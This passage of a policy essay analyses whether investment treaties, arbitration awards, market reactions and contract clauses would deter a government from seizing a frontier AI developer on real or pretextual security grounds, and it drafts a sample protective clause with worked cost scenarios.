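The United States is unusual because its largest foreign investors, from countries such as Japan, Canada, Germany and Britain, already have no access to arbitration against it. They evidently invest for other reasons, so they might not leave just because the US government broke its treaty with Singapore.

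### Whether states pay

An award from investor-state dispute settlement (ISDS) does little to deter a government that never expects to pay it. In *Compliance with ISDS Awards*, Chernykh, Langford and colleagues (2022) questioned the common assumption that states pay because they fear losing investment or having their property seized abroad.

ICSID (2024) studied 151 of its own damages awards, all made before 2022. In 66% of cases the loser paid voluntarily or the two sides settled, and in another 31% the winner went to court to enforce the award. Where the final outcome was known, 97% of winners were satisfied. This figure is probably too high, because it excludes cases still in court and includes partial payments that the winner accepted.

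*Compliance politics and international investment disputes* (Strain, Lie and colleagues, 2024) used only public evidence but included awards made outside ICSID. It found that investors had received at least some of the money in 101 of 236 cases, or 43%. States had clearly refused to pay in 10 cases, and a court or committee had cancelled the award in 17. In the other 108, public sources did not show whether the state had paid.

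If the unknown cases and cancelled awards are left out, investors received money in 91% of cases, which is close to ICSID's figure. But the unknown cases probably include many refusals, because 37 of them were still in court or had only recently left it. The real rate is likely to be between 43% and 91%, and lower for the kind of claim Lab A's investors would have. Strain and colleagues found that half of awards above $1 billion were paid.

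Payment also depends heavily on which country owes the money. Investors received money from Argentina in 83% of cases, but from Venezuela in only 12% and from Spain in 5%. Argentina resisted paying for years. In 2012 the United States withdrew Argentina's trade preferences over unpaid awards to American companies, and in 2013 Argentina settled several awards at a discount. No country could put that kind of pressure on the United States as easily as the United States put it on Argentina.

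Spain is the more worrying example because it is a rich democracy with functioning courts. Wolters Kluwer's *Spain Tops the Ranking as the Most Non-Compliant State* describes a 2024 report that ranked Spain last for compliance. Yet all three main credit-rating agencies upgraded Spain in September 2025, and the government could borrow on better terms than before despite having refused to pay awards for years. Spain has an unusual excuse, since the European Commission says that paying many of these awards would break EU rules on state aid. Lenders may therefore regard its case as special.

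Investors sometimes use an award to get something other than money. The Turkish company Karkey gave up an $845 million award against Pakistan in a settlement that released its detained ships and ended other lawsuits. Egypt and the Spanish-Italian company Unión Fenosa Gas replaced a $2 billion award with a deal to restart a gas plant. Lab A's Singaporean fund might similarly trade its claim for access to the lab's models, which would cost the US government very little.

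### Regulatory chill

Regulatory chill occurs when a government drops, delays or softens a measure because it fears a claim. It would be the clearest evidence that treaties influence decisions before any award. In the best-known example, New Zealand decided to introduce plain tobacco packaging but said in 2013 that it would wait for the result of the legal challenges to Australia's law. Its own rules took effect only in 2018. In *Regulatory Chill in a Warming World*, Tienhaara (2017) warns that fossil-fuel companies could copy tobacco companies' tactic of suing one country to make others hesitate.

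It is hard to know how common such deterrence is, because governments that back down rarely say why. IISD's *Investment Treaties and the Internal Vetting of Regulatory Proposals*, which draws on interviews with 51 policy insiders, mainly in Ontario, found that the risk of claims had changed how ministries checked new environmental proposals. But extra legal checks don't prove that officials would otherwise have adopted stricter rules, and other researchers have found little sign that regulators worry about investment claims.

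The best data cover measures that investors had already challenged. In *Global Value Chains as a Constraint on Sovereignty*, Moehlecke, Thrall and Wellhausen (2023) examined 809 treaty cases filed between 1987 and 2017 and identified a specific disputed regulation in 371 of them. By 2018 governments had abandoned about 24% of those regulations, although the treaties required them only to pay compensation. In 20 cases the government dropped the regulation even after winning.

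The claims may not have changed the government's mind in all these cases, since a new government might have disliked the regulation anyway. Moehlecke and colleagues think states give way mainly when the investor is important to international supply chains, and they found that trade within those chains fell after investors filed claims.

If they are right, Lab A's Korean chipmaker would have more influence than the Singaporean fund, despite having a weaker legal claim, because American developers need its memory chips.

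The 24% figure may also be too high for a pretextual seizure, because the study covers published rules and excludes covert or extralegal government actions. Backing down would also be more embarrassing for a president who had seized a company to punish its leaders than for a ministry repealing a packaging rule, because the president would have to return control of the company to them.

### Lost investment and higher borrowing costs

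The best argument that a seizure would be expensive concerns the government's borrowing costs rather than arbitration awards. The US government owes the public more than $30 trillion. If a seizure made lenders demand 0.01 percentage points more in interest, the government would eventually pay an extra $3 billion every year, as much as the middle estimate for the Singaporean fund's claim.

Markets can also change a president's mind quickly. In April 2025 Donald Trump announced large tariffs on most countries. Share prices fell sharply, and within days the yield on ten-year government bonds rose from about 4% to 4.5%. He suspended many of the tariffs a week after announcing them, saying that people had been getting "a little bit yippy".

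There is some evidence that arbitration itself can damage a country's reputation. Todd Allee and Clint Peinhardt found in 2011 that countries lost foreign investment after investors sued them at ICSID, and lost more if they were defeated. But investors usually sue because a government has treated them badly, and that treatment might have deterred other investors even without a lawsuit.

The threat of a treaty claim evidently didn't deter Argentina from taking 51% of YPF, its largest oil company, from the Spanish company Repsol in 2012. Investors had already sued Argentina under treaties more often than any other country. Repsol began an ICSID case and also threatened to sue companies that helped YPF develop its shale fields. Argentina badly needed foreign partners for the shale, and it agreed fairly quickly, in 2014, to give Repsol $5 billion in bonds, but it kept YPF.

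The United States also needs foreign capital, but investors have fewer good alternatives to it than they had to Argentina. American companies pay for most of the country's AI investment, and foreigners who want shares in the leading developers have to buy them in the United States. Foreign investors joined Anthropic's funding round in May 2026, less than three months after the Pentagon acted against the company. They may have trusted the courts to protect it. A seizure that the courts did not stop would frighten them more, though markets fell in April 2025 after a shock to the whole economy, not to one company.

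A claim of national security might soften the reaction further, because such claims are now common. *State power and the reshaping of investor-state arbitration*, by the law firm Freshfields, reports that eight G20 members adopted laws in 2025 on security threats from foreign investment. Freshfields expects governments to invoke national security for a growing range of investments over the next few years, and says new treaties increasingly include self-judging exceptions.

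| Cost of seizing Lab A | When it would arrive | Who would bear it | Does it need a treaty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitration award | After three to five years or more | Taxpayers, probably under a later president | Yes |
| Fall in AI share prices | Within hours | Investors, most of them American | No |
| Higher interest on government debt | Within days, if at all | Taxpayers | No |
| Loss of staff | Within weeks | The government, as the new controller | No |
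| Foreign export restrictions | Within weeks, if an ally dared | American AI developers and the government | No |

The consequences most likely to worry a president would come early and would not depend on a treaty. A treaty might still make them slightly worse, for example if a published notice of claim persuaded other investors that the official reason for the seizure was false.

### What is different about an AI developer

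Economists use the term "obsolescing bargain" for the way a foreign investor loses bargaining power once it has invested. Before a mining company builds a mine, the government has to offer it good terms. Afterwards the company can't move the mine, so the government can raise taxes or take the mine over. Investment treaties are partly meant to solve this problem.

An AI developer is less exposed to seizure than a mine is. A government that seizes a copper mine can sell copper for decades, but a frontier model may fall behind its rivals within months. A government that took over an AI developer would soon need more chips, more money and the people who know how to train the next model.

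The threat of staff leaving may be the most effective deterrent. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. He was back within five days, faster than any tribunal could have produced a result. But Microsoft had offered the employees jobs, and after a seizure other American companies might be afraid to hire people who had quit rather than work for the government. Foreign employees would also have to think about their visas. If the government mainly wanted to stop Lab A from criticising it, or to use the existing model, it might not care who left.

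A government might believe that controlling the most capable model would decide a war or an election, in which case no plausible arbitration award would deter it from seizing the developer. The United States could also replace a single company's foreign capital by borrowing or taxing. It could not replace Taiwanese chips that way, but Taiwan would be unlikely to withhold them.

Officials may also believe part of their own pretext. If so, they would overestimate their chance of winning in arbitration, because people who think they are acting properly rarely expect to lose. They would also consider any award worth paying to prevent a biological attack. The threat of having to pay compensation works best on officials who know they are doing wrong and expect only modest benefits, and few who seize a trillion-dollar AI company would be in that position.

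### Could fear of claims delay a justified takeover?

The opposite risk is that Lab A's model really is dangerous and the government hesitates to act because it fears a lawsuit. The United States would have little financial reason to hesitate. If officials thought there was a 1% chance that the model would contribute to an attack causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm would be $10 billion, more than three times the $3 billion estimate for the Singaporean claim. An honest government would also be more likely than average to win, particularly under a self-judging exception, so its expected cost would be below $3 billion.

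Even under a stricter treaty, a government can usually act before it has to argue about compensation. The Dutch minister took only 12 days to act at Nexperia, apparently without a security exception to rely on.

The risk is greater for poorer countries. Iberrakene, Lopez Forero and Renard (2026) argue in *Investor‑state dispute settlement mechanisms*, a paper for the French central bank, that possible claims over cancelled fossil-fuel contracts could hinder climate policy, a further problem for emerging economies that already need a lot of finance. A government with a small budget might likewise hesitate to seize an AI data centre owned by a large foreign company. An award of $3 billion could be a large share of its yearly spending, and its officials might reasonably want legal advice first.

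Procedure could also cause delay. If officials in Washington had to clear an emergency order with trade lawyers, as Ontario's ministries did with environmental rules, the review might take a few days, during which somebody could copy or steal the model. But the lawyers might also ask about milder measures, and if the danger allowed time for that, a short delay could prevent an unnecessary takeover.

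## How to write a stronger check

The US–Korea agreement shows how much an investor's claim can depend on a single footnote. Five changes to treaties or contracts would each fix a particular weakness in today's rules, but a government such as the United States would have reasons to refuse all five.

### A closed list of security grounds

Recent American treaties do not define "essential security interest". A treaty would be a stronger check if its security exception listed the dangers that can justify a takeover and explicitly allowed arbitrators to review whether officials honestly believed the danger they cited was real.

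Some treaties already do part of this. The 2018 investment agreement between the EU and Singapore has the usual security exceptions for arms, nuclear materials and international emergencies, as Nadakavukaren and Polanco Lazo show. It also covers measures to protect power, water and communications systems from "deliberate attempts to disable or disrupt" them. Negotiators could add dangers from AI models in the same way. A 1995 treaty between India and the Netherlands, which India later ended, allowed security measures only if the state applied them in good faith, without discrimination and no further than necessary.

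A list can go out of date. One written in 2020 would probably have left out models that automate AI research. The legal scholar Andrew Newcombe has warned that a closed list of exceptions may leave a state with fewer legitimate aims than a treaty with no exceptions at all. A list also does little to stop a state from lying about its reasons, because a careful liar will cite a danger that is on it. The list mainly rules out vague grounds such as technological leadership, so detecting a lie still depends on the good-faith review.

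The United States would object most to the review, because it maintains that only a government can judge its own security. In a 1957 ICJ case, a dissenting judge took the opposite view, writing that no system of law is possible if each state "reserves to itself the power to decide itself what the law is" (quoted in Sauvant and colleagues' book).

### Payment when the danger is real

A government that successfully invokes a security exception usually owes nothing, so it has a financial reason to invent an emergency. If it had to pay for what it took whether or not the exception applied, a false security claim would save it no money.

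Two tribunals have interpreted Canadian trade agreements as requiring compensation even when an exception permits the state's action. In *Bear Creek v. Peru* (2017), Peru had revoked a mining concession after violent protests. The tribunal held that the exception for protecting human life did not apply, and added that Peru had not explained why this protection required it to withhold compensation. In *Eco Oro v. Colombia* (2021), most of the tribunal thought that an environmental exception allowed Colombia to ban mining in a fragile mountain ecosystem but did not excuse it from paying. Critics objected that a state owes compensation only if it has broken a rule, and Canada had told the tribunal that no payment was due. Eco Oro eventually received nothing because it could not prove its loss. A treaty that stated the duty to compensate expressly would avoid the critics' objection.

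*Chapter Eleven Investment* already requires compensation when a government requisitions an investor's property during a war or civil unrest, but the Korean agreement's security exception also covers this requirement. Japan's 2002 treaty with South Korea is better drafted because its exception does not cover one article, which seems to be the one on losses in wars and emergencies.

The obvious reason to refuse is the cost, because a duty to compensate for every fall in the share price could deter an honest government from acting. The duty should probably cover only what the government takes or uses. That would help a Korean chipmaker if the government took its $10 billion of shares, but not if the chipmaker kept the shares and their price fell.

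### Reasons by a deadline

A treaty could give a government a few days to state its reasons in writing, and forbid it to rely later on a danger it knew about but left out. These rules could prevent a government from changing its reasons late, as Colombia did in *Seda*.

Most existing notice duties carry no penalty for silence, but the American War Powers Resolution of 1973 is stricter. A president who sends forces into hostilities must explain why to Congress within 48 hours, and must normally withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress approves. In 2011 the Obama administration kept bombing Libya past the 60-day limit, arguing that the operation did not amount to "hostilities". A clause requiring notice when a government seizes an AI developer should therefore describe the acts that trigger it, such as replacing directors, because officials can argue about the meaning of a word like "takeover".

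Officials could also get around the deadline by listing every danger they can think of. They could fairly object that three days after an alarming test may be too soon to understand a new model. The rule should let them add facts they learn later, although this gives a dishonest government some room to improve its justification.

### A panel that can read secrets

A standing panel whose members already held security clearances could read the tests that a state may withhold from arbitrators and could question the scientists within weeks.

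The United States has a small precedent in aviation security. A panel reviews some decisions by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) to label a person a threat. Its members must hold clearances and may not work for the TSA, according to the Federal Register (2024). But the board that sets up the panel consists mostly of cabinet secretaries, so the panel may not be independent of the president. A similar panel would be little use against a seizure the president had ordered.

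Since 1997 Britain has used "special advocates" in some deportation cases. These are security-cleared lawyers who see the secret evidence and argue against the government for a person who may not see it. Once they have read the evidence, they can barely discuss the case with that person. This restriction might matter less for Lab A, because a former safety researcher could explain the technical questions to the advocate beforehand.

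The biggest weakness of such a panel is probably that the executive normally decides who gets a clearance. In 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend the clearances of lawyers at several firms linked to his opponents, though judges struck down some of the orders. Panel members would need fixed terms, and clearances that the government could not withdraw without the other members' consent. Even then, most people with the right clearance and expertise have worked for the government, and some would hope to do so again.

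A host state would worry about leaks, especially if foreigners sat on the panel. It might accept members from a few allies with which it already shares intelligence. Singapore might not be among them, although its fund has the best treaty claim.

### A contract with the developer

The Americans who own 85% of Lab A have no treaty claim, but a contract could protect them, because contractual rights depend on who made the agreement and for whose benefit, not on the investors' nationality. If the US government promised Lab A that it would take control only on agreed terms and would arbitrate disputes, the company could claim for its own losses, and its shareholders would not have to prove that the loss was theirs.

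A government that took over Lab A's board could have the new directors drop the claim. To prevent that, the contract would need to give the right to sue to someone the new directors could not dismiss, such as an independent trustee acting for all the shareholders.

Some American trade agreements already let investors arbitrate over contracts. *Chapter Eleven Investment* lets only foreign investors bring claims for breach of an "investment agreement", and they must have relied on the contract when they invested. The contract must concern natural resources, services supplied to the public on the government's behalf, or infrastructure that is not mainly for the government's own use. A contract to supply Lab A's model to the Pentagon would not qualify, but a contract to use the model to run a public benefits service might. Even then, a shareholder with 1% of the lab would struggle to show that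 the government had made the contract with its investment.

An ordinary government contract would avoid these limits but face others. Federal law lets agencies agree to binding arbitration only if the agreement states a maximum award, and agencies may not require a company to accept arbitration to get a contract. Agencies also generally cannot promise money that Congress has not provided, so an open-ended promise to pay for a future takeover would need an act of Congress.

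The government would want something in return for protecting developers against seizure. Developers could agree to regular inspections or offer the government a stake like the 5% that Sam Altman has proposed.

### When a later law changes the deal

A stabilisation clause is a promise that later laws will not worsen a contract, or that the government will pay if they do. Such clauses are common in oil and mining contracts. In *Texaco v. Libya* (1977), the arbitrator held that a stabilisation clause prevented Libya from nationalising two companies' oil concessions, and ordered Libya to restore them. Libya settled by supplying about $150 million of crude oil. In *Aminoil v. Kuwait* (1982), Kuwait had promised in 1948 not to annul a sixty-year concession. Most of the tribunal thought that such a general promise did not rule out nationalisation with compensation. An AI developer's contract would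 be safer if it expressly ruled out takeovers and lasted only, say, ten years.

A legislature may still cancel the whole arrangement. Mineralogy, a company controlled by the Australian businessman Clive Palmer, made an agreement with the state of Western Australia in 2001 about mining projects. The responsible minister could respond to the company's proposals in various ways but could not reject them, according to the High Court of Australia's *Mineralogy Pty Ltd & Anor v State of Western Australia* (2021). The government refused to treat a 2012 proposal as valid, and Mineralogy won arbitration awards in 2014 and 2019.

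The company then sought A$30 billion in damages, according to Freshfields' *Australian judicial approval of mining legislation designed to prevent arbitration*. In August 2020 the state parliament passed a law declaring the two awards "of no effect" and the arbitration agreement "never to have been valid". Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Zeph Investments v. Australia* (2026) explains that the agreement had become part of a statute, so another statute could undo it. The High Court unanimously rejected the challenges to the law.

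Palmer tried again under a treaty, through Zeph, a Singaporean company he had made Mineralogy's parent in 2019. The tribunal dismissed the claim in September 2025 because Zeph had paid for Mineralogy with its own worthless shares and so had contributed nothing. Michelle Rowland, Australia's attorney-general, announced that Zeph had to pay A$13.6 million in costs. A Swiss court upheld the decision in 2026, according to Clyde & Co's *Zeph v Australia* (2026).

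Lab A's Singaporean fund would not have this problem, because it paid real money for its shares. If Congress cancelled Lab A's contract, the fund could argue that the cancellation itself broke the treaty. A contract and a treaty together might therefore protect a developer better than either alone.

American owners would have more protection from the courts than Palmer did, if the courts still worked. In the 1980s, US regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising favourable accounting rules. The promises did not stop Congress from later abolishing those rules, but in *United States v. Winstar Corp* (1996) the US Supreme Court held the government liable for damages.

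The Congressional Research Service's *When Congressional Legislation Interferes with Existing Contracts* describes two special defences the government has against such claims. Under the sovereign acts doctrine, it is not liable for "public and general" acts that incidentally interfere with a contract. Taking over one company would be hard to call general, but a law that applied to every developer above a certain size might qualify. Under the unmistakability doctrine, an agency can't sign away Congress's power to regulate unless Congress has clearly allowed it. A contract that promises compensation is therefore safer than one that forbids a takeover.

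*Governmental Liability for Breach of Contract*, an economic study of these rules, finds plausible reasons to treat governments differently from private companies. Congress also has the cruder option of withdrawing the government's consent to be sued. The Supreme Court said in *Lynch v. United States* (1934) that Congress could do this, although it could not cancel its contracts just to save money. Lab A's owners might then have a valid right but no American court to enforce it.

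### A sample clause

The following clause is an illustration, and no treaty or contract contains it. It combines all five ideas and would work best in a contract that Congress had approved.

> 1. This clause applies when the government takes shares in the developer, takes the power to choose its directors, puts its own managers in charge, or requires official consent for the developer's main decisions.
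> 2. The government may do this for security reasons only if it honestly believes that one of the developer's models could seriously help someone make a weapon of mass destruction or attack essential services, that a model has escaped the developer's control, or that someone is about to steal one.
> 3. Within 72 hours of acting, the government must send written reasons to the panel, the developer's previous directors, all shareholders, and the home government of any foreign shareholder with at least 1%. It must publish a version without secrets.
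> 4. The reasons must name the danger, who assessed it and when, the legal power used, and the milder measures officials considered. The government may not later rely on a danger it left out unless it learned of it afterwards. If it sends no reasons in time, it may not justify its action on security grounds.
> 5. Within 30 days, three independent, security-cleared panel members must decide whether the government meets point 2. They may see all the evidence and question the government's scientists. Government control ends after 90 days unless the panel approves new reasons.
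> 6. The government must pay the market price for anything it takes or uses. If it does not meet point 2, it must also return control within seven days and pay all owners, whatever their nationality, for any remaining loss in the value of their shares.

The panel would not decide whether inspectors would have been enough, because a government is more likely to accept a review of its honesty than of its judgment.

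The review date could become a formality. The emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than forty-five years later, because each president had renewed it. Under the sample clause, a renewal would need the panel's approval.

### Lab A under the clause

Suppose again that Lab A's ordinary shares fall by 10%, or $100 billion, after a seizure based on either a genuine finding about biological weapons or a summary that an appointee rewrote.

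| | Genuine finding | Fabricated finding |
|---|---|---|
| After 72 hours | Officials name the danger and the laboratory that found it | Officials must name scientists who could contradict them |
| After 30 days | The panel accepts the reason | The panel sees the original summary and rejects the reason |
| Control of Lab A | The government keeps it, subject to review after 90 days | The government must return it within a week |
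| Payment under the clause | Price of the control shares and of anything the government uses | The same, plus up to $100 billion for lost share value |
| Most that foreign shareholders could recover under current treaties | Probably nothing | $3 billion |

In the genuine case, the government might use $2 billion of Lab A's computing time and staff. It would pay the company for that but owe the shareholders nothing for the fall in the share price. If the clause had promised shareholders their whole loss even here, the government could have owed $100 billion, ten times the expected harm from a 1% chance of a $1 trillion attack. Facing that bill, an honest government might have left a dangerous model alone.

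The fabricated case changes much more. If the government returned control and the price recovered four-fifths of its fall, it would owe the owners $20 billion. If it refused, it would owe the full $100 billion. At the Singaporean fund's middle odds of winning and collecting (30% × 50%), the expected cost of refusing is $15 billion, more than the $10 billion a government might think control is worth.

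American owners account for $12.75 billion of that $15 billion. Covering every foreign shareholder but no Americans would bring the expected cost to only $2.25 billion, so including domestic owners would deter seizure more than extending treaties to Japan and the Gulf.

The panel would still depend on honest witnesses. Officials might rig the test itself instead of the summary, or the scientists might be too frightened to speak. A president who ignored the panel would face a large debt, but nobody outside the government could force him to return Lab A.

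### Democratic objections

Voters might reasonably ask why a Singaporean state fund should have any say in how their government handles a model that could help kill them. The sample clause would give four foreign governments an official document about the takeover and a reason to ask questions. If those governments also had a claim to billions of dollars, they could offer to settle it in exchange for access to the model. The voters' own government would also have to satisfy a panel of three unelected members.

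The Palmer case shows why this worries people. His A$30 billion claim was about A$11,000 for every resident of Western Australia. An elected parliament rejected it, and Australia's highest court agreed. Bonnitcha (2021) pointed out in *Can Clive Palmer use Investor-State Dispute Settlement* that this ended the dispute under Australian law but not internationally. Australia has opposed investor-state arbitration in new agreements since 2022, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog.

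One reply is that the clause leaves an honest government's decision in place, even if the panel thinks it unwise. A takeover justified by a fabricated emergency also has a weak claim to democratic respect, because any public approval was based on false information. And a government can choose to bind itself. In *Winstar*, the U.S. Supreme Court described the capacity to make contracts as "of the essence of sovereignty".

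That last reply is weaker when one administration signs the contract and a later one has to honour it. Approval by Congress and a ten-year limit would help. A government worried about foreign leverage could also leave foreign governments out of the clause and rely on American shareholders, who own most of the leading developers, to enforce it. But the clause would then give allies no way to question the official reason.

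The other objection is that the public would pay owners for a danger they created. Lab A's shareholders hoped to profit from a powerful model, and they would be paid when it turned out to be too dangerous to leave in their hands. The clause partly answers this because owners would get nothing for a fall in the share price when the danger is real. But the government would still pay the market price for any shares it took, and that price could include profits the company expected to make by exposing other people to risk.

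Governments sometimes pay owners for dangerous property. The US Department of Agriculture compensates farmers when it destroys healthy birds to contain avian flu, partly so that farmers will report outbreaks. Since 2024 it has required farms with a previous outbreak to pass a biosecurity audit before it will pay for another. A contract with an AI developer could reduce payment if the developer had broken safety law or hidden test results, just as the Yukos tribunal reduced damages because of Yukos's tax abuses. A dishonest government would then have a reason to invent safety violations, so the panel would also have to decide whether the alleged violations had happened.

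Taxpayers would also pay for their leaders' dishonesty. A $100 billion award would cost each American household about $750, while the official who rewrote the summary might pay nothing. Congress could cap the total at $20 billion, which would fit the federal rule that arbitration agreements must state a maximum award. But the expected cost of inventing an emergency would then fall from $15 billion to $3 billion, and control of Lab A might be worth much more than that to the people who wanted it.
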